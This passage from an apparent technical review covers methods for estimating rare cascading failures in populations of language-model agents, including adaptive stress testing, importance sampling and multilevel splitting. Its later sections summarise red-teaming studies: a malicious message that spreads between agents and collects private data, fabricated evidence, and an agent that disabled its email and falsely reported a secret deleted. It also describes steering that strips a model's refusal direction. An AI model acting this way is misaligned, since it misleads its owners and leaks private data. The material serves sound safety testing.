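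*Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* reports that, in driving, AST tends to repeat the same types of failure and to find collisions that no car could have avoided. The paper proposes changes to the reward to address both problems. Starting from many different situations, as in the aircraft study, also produces more variety. Engineers can exclude a known type of failure from the failure event and search again, but only if they can define that type precisely.

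Finally, AST does not estimate how likely the system is to fail. In the flight-path study, 88% of the runs the search chose failed, compared with 0.1% of random runs. The 88% reflects how strongly the search concentrated on failures it had already found. Where disturbances are discrete, the tester can add up the probabilities of the distinct failures found, but this gives only a lower bound on the failure probability. For the purchasing agents, that bound would be useless, because their failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of at least 10^38 patterns.

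## From two aircraft to hundreds of interacting agents

Lee and colleagues also ran AST on encounters between three aircraft, all carrying ACAS X. They ran 1,000 iterations from each of 100 starting situations, and 25 of the 100 searches found a near mid-air collision. In one group of these, ACAS X gave all three pilots the same climb rate. The pilots complied, so the aircraft gained no vertical separation as they closed horizontally. In one example, the near-collision came 38 seconds into the encounter.

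The cause was the way the aircraft coordinate. When ACAS X issues advice, it also sends a message to each nearby aircraft so that the two aircraft do not both climb or both descend. In effect, each exchange of messages settles which aircraft of a pair will climb and which will descend. Three aircraft form three pairs, which gives eight possible combinations. In six of them, one aircraft passes above both others, one passes below both, and the third receives conflicting messages and stays level while the others move around it. In the other two, the instructions are circular, such as A passing above B, B above C, and C above A. Every aircraft then receives conflicting messages, and none of them moves out of the way.

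No test with two aircraft could have shown this, because an aircraft can receive conflicting messages only from at least two others. The developers of ACAS X and TCAS already knew of the problem, which is very rare in practice, and were working on it. But the search found it without any information about how the aircraft coordinate.

Only 18 of the 100 two-aircraft searches found a near-collision, but this does not show that a third aircraft raises the risk. The three-aircraft searches used the Star model, in which all the aircraft would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. The two-aircraft searches started from situations based on radar data and ran for twice as many iterations. Even with identical set-ups, chance alone would produce a gap as large as 25 to 18 more than one time in five. A fair comparison would use the Star model and the same number of iterations for both.

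### Why more agents make the search harder

With 200 purchasing agents whose tools can each work or fail, there are 2^200, or about 10^60, possible disturbances per round. Tree search over random seeds doesn't have to list them all, but it still has to draw one that causes a failure. Suppose a cascade starts only if three particular tools fail in the same round, which has a probability of 10^-6. A search of 2,000 runs draws at most 100,000 rounds, so its chance of drawing that combination is at most about 10%. The search can't build up the combination one tool at a time, because each seed sets all 200 tools at once.

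If the search does find a cascade, it then has to learn which disturbances mattered. An average run contains 100 tool failures. If three of them started the cascade, the other 97 receive the same credit, and the search will tend to repeat them too. (Finding the smallest set of faults that is enough to start a cascade is a search problem in itself.)

Evidence from real systems suggests that the important steps are easy to misidentify. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 published failures of multi-agent language-model systems, using AI tools to help annotate them. Faults usually entered early, often before the step that human annotators had called decisive. In most failed runs, the record already contained evidence that could have stopped the failure, but no agent used it. A search that rewards only the last few steps before a failure would focus on the wrong part of such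 runs.

The disturbance model also becomes harder to build. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, point out that AST needs a probability for the actions of every agent in the environment. They argue that working out this distribution may be infeasible when the actions are discrete and depend on what other agents do. Messages between AI agents have both properties.

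### Replaying language-model agents

Replaying seeds to return to an earlier state may not work with a model on a provider's servers. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that the outputs of such models vary even at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness. Computers round as they add, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Providers process requests in batches, and the batch size can affect the order. The difference occasionally changes a token, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ. A model run locally with a fixed seed, one request at a time, does replay exactly.

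If replay is inexact, one node in the search tree will represent several different states, and its average reward will combine their rewards. Recording and reusing the model's replies avoids this. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a tool that can take some steps of a run from the record and execute the others live with new code. A full replay makes no model calls and gave identical results in 20 repetitions. Chawla and Koul tested the tool on only six recorded failures, with simulated model calls, so it is unclear how well it would handle a large population of agents.

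Recording the model is not always enough to reproduce a run, because an agent's tools can also behave randomly. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) reran the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated environment of everyday apps. Only 42 runs passed all the checks when they restored just the declared settings, but 68 passed when they also reset the random number generator before each interaction. Most of the additional 26 had differed only in their printed output. In one case, however, the same request got the same response but changed the database differently, so comparing the responses would not have revealed the difference.

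Once the search changes something, however, the affected agents have to run live. If each affected agent affects one more agent per round, their number doubles every round, and after eight rounds all 200 have to run live.

*The Replay Gap* (2026) measured this divergence in single agents. The researchers replayed the first part of a run and then let a model continue live. The replayed part matched the original in all but one of 11,702 actions. They compared the live continuation with the original using an edit distance that is 0 when the actions are identical and about 1 when they have almost nothing in common. When the same model continued from an early point, the distance averaged 0.63 for one model and 0.19 for another. When a different model took over, it rose above 0.9. A single continuation therefore shows only one of many possible outcomes, so the tester needs several from each branching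 point.

This also affects the likelihood of a failure. If a cascade happened only because an agent gave a reply with a probability of 0.01, the cascade is 100 times less likely than its tool failures alone. Repeated runs with the same tool failures would show this.

Existing replay tools only partly support this work. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder with an experimental mode for replaying a run with changes. In this mode, a changed model reply affects the rest of the rerun, but a changed tool result alters only the saved output. A search over tool failures would need changed tool results to affect the rest of the rerun too.

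### The cost of running the aircraft search unchanged

One run of the purchasing example involves 200 agents and 50 rounds, which takes 10,000 model calls if each decision takes one call. A search with 2,000 iterations therefore takes 20 million calls and costs $20,000 at an assumed price of a tenth of a cent per call.

That is the cost of searching from a single starting situation. In their two-aircraft study, Lee and colleagues searched from 100 situations. Searching from that many here would cost $2 million. Their comparison of ACAS X with TCAS used 2,700 situations, 3,000 iterations and two simulators running side by side. On the same assumptions, one direction of that comparison would cost $162 million.

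Time is a smaller obstacle. If all the agents in a round answer in parallel and each round takes a second, 2,000 runs done one after another take about 28 hours.

Even if the search reused recorded replies, it would still have to run most of the 50 rounds live, because most branches of the search tree are only a few steps deep. A surrogate model, which is a statistical approximation of the simulator that takes little compute to run, could reduce the number of full runs. The alternative is to search a smaller space.

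### Ways to reduce the search

The simplest restriction is to let the search disturb only a few agents at a time. In *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) simulated a car turning left at a junction while four others approached. Each of the four had seven options at every step, such as slowing down, speeding up or switching its turn signal, giving 2,401 combinations. Letting only one car act at each step reduced this to 28. For the purchasing agents, allowing at most one tool failure per round would leave 201 options instead of 10^60. The search could still find a cascade that builds up over several rounds, but it would miss any that needs two tools to fail at once. The tester can recover some of these by adding the failure of a shared provider as a single disturbance.

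Du and Driggs-Campbell instead limited their search to the eight vehicles nearest the test car, out of 40 on the road. With five actions each, those eight still have 390,625 possible combinations per step. The restriction misses failures that begin farther away, such as a distant car braking and causing a chain of reactions. In an agent ecosystem, the equivalent is a false record that starts several contacts away from the agents the tester is watching.

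A more ambitious approach is to solve small parts of the problem and then combine the solutions. Corso and colleagues did this by treating their five-car scene as four pairs, each consisting of the test car and one other. In their simplified model, a car has 900 possible states. A pair then has 810,000, while five cars have about 6 × 10^14. For a pair, they could calculate the probability of a collision from every state by working backwards from the collisions:

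v(s) = sum over all disturbances x of p(x | s) × v(s′)

Here v(s) is the probability of eventually failing from state s, and s′ is the state that follows disturbance x. A neural network then learned from simulations of the full scene how to weight each pair in each situation. The resulting search caused a collision in 22% of runs, compared with 0.11% for plain Monte Carlo and 3.3% when all disturbances were equally likely. In one collision, another car signalled a turn but went straight, and the test car pulled out too early.

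The pairs contain no information about failures that need three participants, such as the conflicting messages between aircraft. Part of the neural network learns directly from the full scene, so it could in principle learn about these failures, but only if they occur in its training runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (2019) therefore used a larger basic scene, with a car, a pedestrian and an obstacle, to include interactions between cars and pedestrians. The computation still grows only in proportion to the number of road users.

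Larger building blocks may not be enough for an agent ecosystem. Suppose an agent acts on a false record only after hearing it from two different contacts. In tests of pairs, the record never spreads. In tests of ten agents, it may die out every time because few agents have two contacts who hold it, but it could still spread widely through a densely connected population of 200. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) proposes studying such effects by specifying the local rules exactly, running the whole population, and varying the conditions to find the threshold at which harm appears. This is mainly a proposed research method, although Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues have applied it to herding in a simulated news feed.

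Another option is to group identical agents. If 200 agents use the same model and instructions, the outcome may depend only on how many of them lose their tools. A single group would then have 201 possible counts per round, and four groups of 50 would have about 6.8 million combinations of counts. There seems to be no published test of this idea on language-model agents. Grouping would miss cascades that depend on which agents fail, for example because some have many more contacts than others. Identical agents also become different as they build up memories, so a grouping that is reasonable in round 1 may be wrong by round 40.

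The tester can also direct the search towards critical states, which are unusually close to failure. Du and Driggs-Campbell asked people to label driving situations as dangerous or safe, trained a neural network on the labels, and rewarded the search for reaching situations that the network rated dangerous. In one set-up, the median share of time steps that broke a formal set of driving-safety rules rose from 21% to 32%. But the danger rating replaced the likelihood in the reward, so the search no longer favoured likely failures. It would also tend to miss failures that develop from situations people consider harmless. This could be a serious weakness with AI agents if faults often enter before the step that people think is decisive.

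Starting new runs from saved critical states would further reduce the computation needed, but the tester has to weight the results by the probability of reaching those states. For example, a cascade might follow in 1% of runs started with 20 agents holding a false record. If only one in 1,000 ordinary runs reaches that state, this route contributes 10^-5 to the failure probability.

Finally, the tester can train several adversaries that work together, each controlling a small part of the environment. *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* (2019) applies this approach to systems such as self-driving cars and drones, and limits what each adversary may do. The adversaries learn to react to the system under test instead of following a fixed sequence, which may stop working when engineers change the system and so require a new search. With 200 agents, each adversary would choose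 only for its own part, so none would face 10^60 options. But if a failure needs three adversaries to act in the same round, none of them is rewarded for acting alone, and they may never learn to act together. They may also settle on one joint plan and stop looking for others.

### What researchers have tested on agent populations

The largest relevant test is Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026). Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The researchers attacked a live internal platform where more than 100 agents, each representing a person, posted in forums, exchanged messages and traded. The agents had been running for weeks and built up memories and reputations.

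The researchers found four kinds of failure that tests of single agents would miss. A malicious message spread from agent to agent and collected private data on the way. A false accusation against one agent drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented supporting evidence. Several accounts controlled by one attacker vouched for each other and persuaded agents to disclose information. An attacker also obtained private data through an intermediary agent, without direct contact with the agent that held it.

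The results are narrower than the platform's scale may suggest. The spreading message reached all six agents in a test group and circulated for more than twelve minutes. *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (Huang, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a later article by some of the same researchers, puts the number at more than 100, but the original report gives six. The test shows that such a message can keep itself going, but not that it would reach most of a large population.

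Automated search is also difficult on a live platform because the agents remember earlier attacks. After one agent wrote a popular post about privacy, others echoed it when they refused attacks that had worked before. This is encouraging for defence, but a second attempt does not start from the same state as the first. AST would need a copy of the platform that it could reset thousands of times.

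Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, studied a much smaller population in more detail. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break six agents, four on one chat server and two on another. The agents had email accounts, persistent memory and control of their own virtual machines. In one case, an agent that had agreed to keep a secret for someone other than its owner disabled its own email program and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still in the mailbox. In another case, an agent gave an outsider a list of 124 emails. Most of the agents' actions followed a human request, so the study shows more about how people can manipulate agents than about how failures spread between them. The false report of a deletion is one more reason to define the failure event from the system's records rather than from what an agent reports.

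In both studies, people devised the attacks and decided what to try next. This is a good way to find kinds of failure that nobody had listed beforehand. But neither study used a disturbance model, so the results cannot show which failures are most likely. Shapira and colleagues say they set out to establish that vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate how often failures happen.

Other work automates parts of the process. Huang and colleagues generated about 30,000 negotiating strategies with a language model, but tested them on one buyer and one seller. *MA-Mesh* injects faults at random and does not use the results to choose the next fault. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026) exposes five multi-agent designs to a known distribution of difficult inputs, which is closer to a disturbance model. It measures how the designs respond but does not search for likely failures. *Rare Event Analysis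 of Large Language Models* (2026) and *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) apply rare-event methods, but only to the output of a single model.

No study published by early December 2026 appears to apply AST itself to a population of language-model agents. *Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) reviews uses of AST on aircraft, cars and ships, and its only language-model example is the work on single planners by Chakraborty and colleagues. Cost does not fully explain the gap, since a search with 20 agents, 10 rounds and 2,000 iterations would need 400,000 model calls, or $400 at the price assumed above. If the agents ran on a local model with fixed seeds, the search could return exactly to earlier states. It could then be compared with random simulation using the same number of calls,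 and repeating the comparison with 50 and then 100 agents would show how quickly any advantage of AST disappears.

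## Estimating the probability of failure by importance sampling

AST makes failures more common in simulation, so the fraction of its runs that fail is not an estimate of how often the real system will fail. Importance sampling also does this, but it corrects for how much more likely each run is in the simulation than in reality.

The tester draws disturbance sequences from a second distribution q, the *proposal*, in place of the disturbance model p. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the failure probability P unchanged:

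P = sum of p(x) over all failing x = sum of q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] over all failing x

The last expression is an average over runs drawn from q, in which a failing run counts as its *weight*, p(x)/q(x), and any other run counts as zero. If the proposal makes a certain failure 1,000 times as common, each occurrence has a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate from N runs is the total weight of the failures divided by N. On average it equals P exactly, as long as every failure possible under p is also possible under q.

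The best proposal is the distribution of failures itself:

q*(x) = p(x)/P if x ends in failure, and 0 otherwise

Every run drawn from the ideal sampling distribution q* would fail and have a weight of exactly P, the probability of failure, so a single run would be enough to find P. But the formula for q* contains P, so practical methods can only approximate q*.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* splits the error of such an approximation into two parts. Let r be the share of proposal runs that fail. Let D be the variance of the weights among those failures, divided by the square of their mean. Then

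N × (relative error)² = (1 − r)/r + D/r

The first part is large if failures are still rare under the proposal, and the second if their weights are very uneven.

### Three outages that matter and 10,000 that don't

Suppose a cascade starts if three particular tools are out, and each is out independently with probability 0.01, so P is 10^-6. Let the proposal raise each probability to 0.5. One run in eight then has all three outages, with a weight of (0.01/0.5)³, or 8 × 10^-6. (If the outages had a common cause, the weights would have to use their joint probability.) The average is 1/8 × 8 × 10^-6 = 10^-6, which equals P. All the failures have the same weight, so D is zero and the formula gives (1 − 1/8)/(1/8) = 7. A relative error of 10% takes about 700 runs, compared with 100 million for plain Monte Carlo.

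Now add 10,000 other outage chances that have no effect on the cascade, about as many as the purchasing example has in 50 rounds. The tester doesn't know that they are irrelevant and doubles each of them from 0.01 to 0.02. Each one multiplies the run's weight by 0.01/0.02 if the outage happens and by 0.99/0.98 if it doesn't. The average of this factor is 1, so the estimate is still correct on average. But the average of its square is

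0.01²/0.02 + 0.99²/0.98 ≈ 1.0051

and 1.0051 multiplied by itself 10,000 times is about 10^22. The number of runs required grows by roughly the same factor.

A typical run from this proposal has 200 irrelevant outages, which multiply its weight by about 10^-17. The correct average depends on runs with about 100 outages, as in reality, but the proposal produces that few only about twice in 10^15 runs. A batch of 700 runs would almost certainly contain none of these, and its estimate would typically be millions of times too low. This problem is called weight degeneracy. A tester who knows which outages are irrelevant can avoid it by leaving their probabilities at 0.01, which makes their factors exactly 1.

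### When the weights look healthy but the answer is wrong

Testers often check for degeneracy with the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. A thousand equal weights give 1,000. If one weight is 1,000 and the other 999 are 1, the result is about 4, because a single run accounts for half the total weight.

This check can't detect a kind of failure that the proposal has missed. In the earlier ecosystem, a cascade starts if three particular agents lose their tools in the same round, or if any five of 30 others do. A tester who knows only about the three raises their outage probabilities to 0.5 and leaves the rest alone. In 700 runs, about 88 cascades occur, all with equal weights, so the effective sample size is the full 88. The estimate is about 10^-6, with an apparent error of 10%. The true probability is about 13 times higher,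 because most cascades start with the other 30 agents.

More than 99% of such batches contain no five-agent cascade, so the tester would probably get a similar answer by repeating the experiment. If a cascade does occur in a run where all three tools work, that run has a weight of about 7.8, and the estimate jumps to 0.011, nearly 900 times too high. A sudden jump like this is a sign that the proposal samples some kind of failure too rarely.

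One common precaution is to draw a fixed share of runs, say 10%, from the disturbance model itself, so that no weight can exceed 10. This limits the damage from a missed failure, but it finds that failure no faster than plain Monte Carlo would. A tester who knows both routes can do much better by drawing half the runs from the first proposal and half from another that raises the 30 agents' outage probabilities to 1/6. If each weight uses the average of the two proposals' probabilities as its denominator, about 720 runs are enough for a 10% error in the total failure probability.

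### Learning the proposal from near-failures

The cross-entropy method starts with a family of distributions, such as one adjustable outage probability per tool, and looks for the member closest to the distribution of failures. Corso and colleagues describe it as a loop:

1. Draw a batch of runs from the current proposal, starting with one close to the disturbance model.
2. If few runs fail, relax the definition of failure until a chosen share of the batch, usually between 1% and 20%, meets it.
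3. Fit the proposal to those runs, counting each in proportion to its weight.
4. Repeat until the relaxed definition matches the real one.

When outages are independent, the fitting step sets each tool's new outage probability to the weighted share of the selected runs in which that tool was out. In the three-tool example, with unlimited data, the method would set the three relevant probabilities to 1 and leave the others at 0.01, which is the best possible proposal.

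The irrelevant outages cause trouble again when data is limited. Suppose the last fit uses 100 equally weighted failures. More than a third of the irrelevant outages will not have occurred in any of them, so the method sets their probabilities to zero and the proposal can never produce them. With 1,000 failures, the fitted probabilities scatter around 0.01 by about 0.003. Over 10,000 outages, these small errors multiply the average squared weight by roughly 20,000. Keeping that factor near 3 takes about 10,000 failures, one for each adjustable probability. The tester can instead adjust only the outages that are clearly more common among failures. They are easy to identify here, because the three relevant tools are out in every failure and a typical irrelevant one is out in 1%.

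Researchers have used the method to estimate failure probabilities for aircraft collision avoidance and automated driving, usually with simple families such as the normal distribution, for which the best fit has an exact formula. These families can't represent a case where a disturbance matters only in certain situations. A state-dependent proposal can. If v(s) is again the probability of eventually failing from state s, and s′ the next state, the ideal proposal at each step is

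q(x | s) = p(x | s) × v(s′)/v(s)

Each step contributes a factor of v(s)/v(s′) to the weight. When these factors are multiplied over a run, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the value at the start, P, divided by the value at failure, 1. An outage that doesn't change the chance of failure keeps its true probability, so it causes no degeneracy. However, v is hard to calculate. Corso (2021), in *Algorithms for black-box safety validation*, found this kind of proposal more efficient than standard ones but noted that the size of the state space may limit it.

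### Generative models of failure

Newer methods replace the simple family with a generative model, the kind of neural network used to produce images. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* trains a diffusion model, which takes a desired failure score as input and turns random noise into a disturbance sequence in many small steps. In each round, the model generates sequences for scores between the current threshold and real failure, and the simulator measures the scores they produce. The model then trains on the lowest-scoring sequences collected so far.

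The researchers compared the method with AST and with the cross-entropy method using a mixture of two normal distributions. In the first test, errors in a lunar lander's position and orientation readings could make it miss its landing pad. The true failure probability was 5.6 × 10^-7, so collecting 1,000 real failures for comparison took two billion random runs, or 520 days on one processor core. Each of the three methods had only 100,000 runs, in which plain Monte Carlo would find 0.06 failures on average. The second test was the F-16's ground collision avoidance system, with 1,200 disturbance values per run. Coverage is the share of real failures that have a generated failure nearby.

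| | Diffusion model | Cross-entropy | AST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander: generated runs that fail | 67% | 0% | 91% |
| Lander: coverage | 88% | none | 3% |
| F-16: generated runs that fail | 69% | 42% | 41% |
| F-16: coverage | 98% | 34% | 0.2% |

AST made the lander fail most reliably, but the failures it found were nearly identical. Using it as the proposal distribution would have led to the confident underestimate described above. Measuring coverage reveals this lack of variety but requires a large sample of real failures, which testers rarely have. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also measures coverage, for a model that generates the observation errors behind collisions.

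Neither the 67% nor the coverage is a failure probability. To calculate weights, the tester needs the probability density of each sequence under the model, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model. A normalising flow provides it exactly, because it transforms a simple distribution through reversible steps. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (Helal and Elvira, 2026) trains several proposals that share one flow. A penalty for overlap pushes the proposals towards different kinds of failure, and some of the training samples come from a broad distribution in case every proposal misses one. The method needs no example failures to start from, but it works on continuous quantities, and Helal and Elvira describe a problem with more than 20 variables as high-dimensional. The purchasing example has 10,000 yes-or-no variables.

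### Rare outputs of a language model

With language models, the uncertain quantity can be the text itself. A model that almost always refuses a harmful request can still comply once in 10,000 attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates such probabilities by using a less cautious version of the model as the proposal. The researchers create this version by activation steering. They compare the model's internal activations on harmful and harmless requests to find the direction associated with refusing, then partly remove it while the model writes. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one.

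That ratio is a product with one factor per token, so long answers risk degeneracy. Angell and colleagues limit this risk by blending the original model's token probabilities into the proposal, and by switching back to the original model after a certain number of tokens, which makes every later factor 1. They use the cross-entropy method to choose the steering strength, the blend and the switching point.

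The experiments covered five models and 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but when it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Importance sampling generally produced estimates that matched those from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities near 10^-4. The comparison excluded requests that produced no harmful answer in 10,000 ordinary attempts, so it can't confirm estimates much below 10^-4.

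Some estimates are far lower, such as 5 × 10^-12 for one request to the model Phi-4. The highest estimate among 25 rewordings of that request was 1.5 × 10^-3. Ordinary sampling supports the high estimates. The very low one is harder to trust, because the estimate would also be tiny if a thousand steered answers missed the usual way the model arrives at a harmful reply.

Since wording matters so much, an estimate for one request is a poor guide to risk in deployment. Angell and colleagues therefore estimate the risk for many requests and calculate how likely the worst of n new ones is to exceed a given level. If F is the share of requests below that level, this probability is 1 − F^n. When one request in 1,000 exceeds the level, 1,000 new requests have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. Their predictions matched held-out data well, but the data consisted of rewordings of the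 same 309 requests, so most "new" requests probably closely resembled ones already measured.

### Changing the model's weights

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* trains a new version of the model to serve as the proposal. In each of 300 rounds, the current proposal generates 128 outputs. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to increase a score, which is a signal that rises as the event gets closer minus a penalty for departing from the original model's probabilities at each token. The penalty becomes stronger if the effective sample size falls too low.

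The researchers tested the method on GPT-2 Small (about 120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (about 2.6 billion), using 319 events with probabilities as low as 10^-9. Most events were the appearance of a particular token in a short story. These events are artificial, but their probabilities can be checked. The token almost never appears in ordinary runs, but the model computes its probability at every step. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an accurate reference value, which had an error of 1.3% for the rarest event.

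A method succeeded if 95% of its repeated estimates fell within a factor of ten of the reference. For GPT-2 outputs of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between 10^-8 and 10^-7, the method needed about 1,100 samples, while plain Monte Carlo needed 92 million. Including training, which took most of the computing time, the method ran for 37 minutes, compared with an estimated 25 days for plain Monte Carlo, a gain of about 950 times. The average gain for events in this range stayed above 800 at all three output lengths tested, even when estimates had to be within a factor of about three. The cross-entropy methods tested gave no measurable gain at 50 tokens.

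Gains were smaller when several tokens had to appear. The largest gain was a factor of 35 for three tokens in a fixed order and 11 for three in any order, which can happen in more ways. A practical limitation is that the tester needs a training signal. For a token, its log-probability works well. For an agent that deletes important data, the researchers suggest using the probability of the delete command, but in a preliminary test the error grew as the signal matched the event less closely.

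Monte Carlo needs a thousand times more runs at a probability of 10^-7 than at 10^-4, so almost any working method looks better on rarer events. These figures therefore don't show that retraining is 40 or 80 times better than activation steering. For an event with a probability near 10^-4, three tokens appearing in order, Iterative Unalignment needed 113 times fewer samples than Monte Carlo but more than twice as much total computing, because of the training. A version of Iterative Unalignment that steered activations instead of changing the network's weights performed worse, but the researchers did not test the method of Angell and colleagues, which requires examples of the target behaviour.

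They also show that the usual error measure, the average squared relative error, can make a bad estimator look good. An estimate that is far too low adds at most 1 to the sum being averaged, while one that is ten times too high adds 81. In one comparison, the event with the worst estimates, mostly far too low, showed the largest improvement over Monte Carlo by this measure. They therefore measure how many factors of ten an estimate is off by, in either direction.

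### From one model to many agents

Both language-model studies estimate the output of one fairly small model given one fixed prompt at a time. Angell and colleagues give a formula for multi-turn conversations that multiplies the ratios from every turn, but they leave testing it to future work. In an ecosystem, the ratios would multiply across agents as well. If each generated token multiplied the average squared weight by 1.01, 50 tokens would multiply it by 1.6, which is harmless. But 200 agents each writing 50 tokens in each of 50 rounds would generate 500,000 tokens and multiply it by more than 10^2,000.

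The tester can avoid this by changing only the disturbances that matter and letting all the agents run normally. The agents' text then adds nothing to the weights, and the tester doesn't need access to the models' internals. For a cascade that always follows three known outages, the 700 runs in the first example, with 200 agents and 50 rounds each, would take seven million model calls. At a tenth of a cent per call, that is $7,000, compared with $1 billion for plain Monte Carlo. But the tester has to know which outages to change. A tester who doesn't can copy runs that are heading towards failure, as Weighted Ensemble does, and leave every disturbance at its true probability.

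## Estimating the probability of a cascade by multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting estimates a small probability as a product of larger ones. Before 100 purchasing agents can act on the same false record, the number doing so has to reach 10, then 25, then 50. Each of these steps is far more likely than the whole cascade, so a tester can estimate its probability with a moderate number of runs.

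Let D_k be the event that a run reaches level k, where the last level, m, is the failure itself. No run can reach a level without reaching the ones below it, so

P(failure) = P(D₁) × P(D₂ | D₁) × … × P(D_m | D_{m−1})

To apply this, the tester needs a progress score for unfinished runs. Here it is the largest number of agents that have so far acted on the same false record in one round. The method then goes like this:

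1. Start N runs. When a run first reaches the lowest level, save its complete state and stop it. Let the others continue to the end of round 50.
2. Divide the number of saved states by N. This estimates the probability of reaching the level.
3. Draw N states at random from the saved ones, with repeats, and continue each with fresh random numbers until it reaches the next level or the run ends.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to the last level, then multiply the estimated probabilities.

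If a run jumps from 8 affected agents to 30 in one round, it passes the first two levels at once, and its copies immediately count as successes at the second.

Copying changes how many runs explore a situation, but not the probabilities of what happens next. Every tool still fails with probability 0.01, and every agent still draws its text from the unaltered model. The tester therefore needs no importance weights to correct for altered probabilities, and doesn't have to know which outages matter. Each copy needs fresh random numbers, because otherwise all the copies of a run would do the same thing.

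### Four levels for 200 agents

The assumed conditional probabilities of reaching 10, 25, 50 and 100 agents are 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and 0.1. Their product is 10^-5, the failure probability used throughout the example. The table shows what to expect from 8,600 runs per level.

| Affected agents | Probability p, given the previous level | Runs that get there | (1 − p)/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | 172 | 49 |
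| 25 | 0.05 | 430 | 19 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 860 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 860 | 9 |

As in plain Monte Carlo, the estimate of each p has a relative variance of (1 − p)/(Np). If the four estimates are independent, the relative variance of their product is roughly the sum of their relative variances, which is 86/N. With N = 8,600, this is 0.01, or a relative error of 10%.

The total is 34,400 partial runs, compared with ten million full runs for plain Monte Carlo. Even if all of the partial runs took the full 50 rounds, they would need 344 million model calls. At a tenth of a cent per call, that is $344,000 instead of $100 million. Importance sampling was much cheaper still in the three-outage example, but it required the tester to know already which outages to change.

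Splitting's advantage over plain Monte Carlo grows as failures become rarer. Plain Monte Carlo requires computation proportional to 1/P, where P is the failure probability. Under ideal conditions, splitting requires computation proportional to the square of log P, according to Wadman, Crommelin and Frank (2014), in *A Separated Splitting Technique for Disconnected Rare Event Sets*. If P falls from 10^-5 to 10^-10, plain Monte Carlo needs 100,000 times as much computation, while splitting needs only four times as much.

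Conditions are ideal when every state saved at a level is equally likely to lead to the next level. The 8,600 runs at the second level all start from about 172 states, with some 50 copies of each. If only a few of those states are dangerous, the error will be much larger than 10%.

### Choosing the levels

In theory, the best conditional probability at each level is about 0.2. For the purchasing agents, seven levels, each with a probability of 0.19, would need about 20,500 partial runs for the same precision. But the tester doesn't know in advance which numbers of agents would give these probabilities. To find suitable levels, Wadman and colleagues do a small pilot run with 20 evenly spaced levels, then merge those that nearly every run passes and divide those that hardly any run passes.

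The number of copies also needs care. Some versions of splitting make a fixed number of copies whenever a run reaches a level. If that number is three times too high at each of seven levels, the tester gets about 2,000 times as many runs as planned. If it is three times too low, the runs will probably die out. Fixing the number of runs per level prevents the excess, but the estimate is still zero if no run reaches the next level. Wadman and colleagues avoid this by starting runs at each level until a set number reach the next. With that number set to 100, the purchasing example would take about 9,000 partial runs and give an error of about 20%.

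Adaptive splitting sets the levels during the experiment. The tester runs all N simulations to the end, notes the highest progress score in each, and places the first level so that the best 20% pass it. The tester then replaces the other 80% with copies of those runs, starting each copy from the moment the original passed the level. The tester runs the copies to the end, sets the next level in the same way, and continues until at least 20% of the runs end in failure. For the purchasing agents this would take seven levels, after which about 78% of the runs would fail, because 0.2^7 × 0.78 is 10^-5. When the score is a whole number of agents, many runs will tie, so the tester should multiply by the share that passed each level instead of assuming 20%.

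### Blackouts on test grids

The closest engineering problem to an agent cascade is a blackout in which the loss of one power line overloads others. Kim, Bucklew and Dobson (2013), in *Splitting Method for Speedy Simulation of Cascading Blackouts*, used splitting to estimate the probability distribution of blackout size, and report that it quickly reached large blackouts that other methods could not. Estimating the whole distribution takes no extra runs, because splitting already estimates the probabilities of smaller blackouts to find those of larger ones. In the purchasing example, the same runs give a probability of 10^-3 that 25 agents are affected and 10^-4 that 50 are.

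Wang, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Efficient Splitting Simulation for Blackout Analysis*, tested a splitting technique on a standard model grid with 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and consumers connect. They report a dramatic improvement in efficiency. They also used the technique to locate vulnerable links, whose failure leads to the highest probabilities of a blackout. (A different approach, by Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, adds up the risk from small sets of line failures that a search has found.)

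In those studies, the randomness occurs during the cascade. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Probabilistic Simulations of Cascading Outages in Power Systems*, made the initial conditions random instead. On the 118-bus grid, they varied consumption, wind and sunshine, then removed one particular line. Their simulator repeatedly disconnects the most overloaded line until nothing is overloaded or the power flow collapses. The rare event was a cascade that disconnected more than 14 lines.

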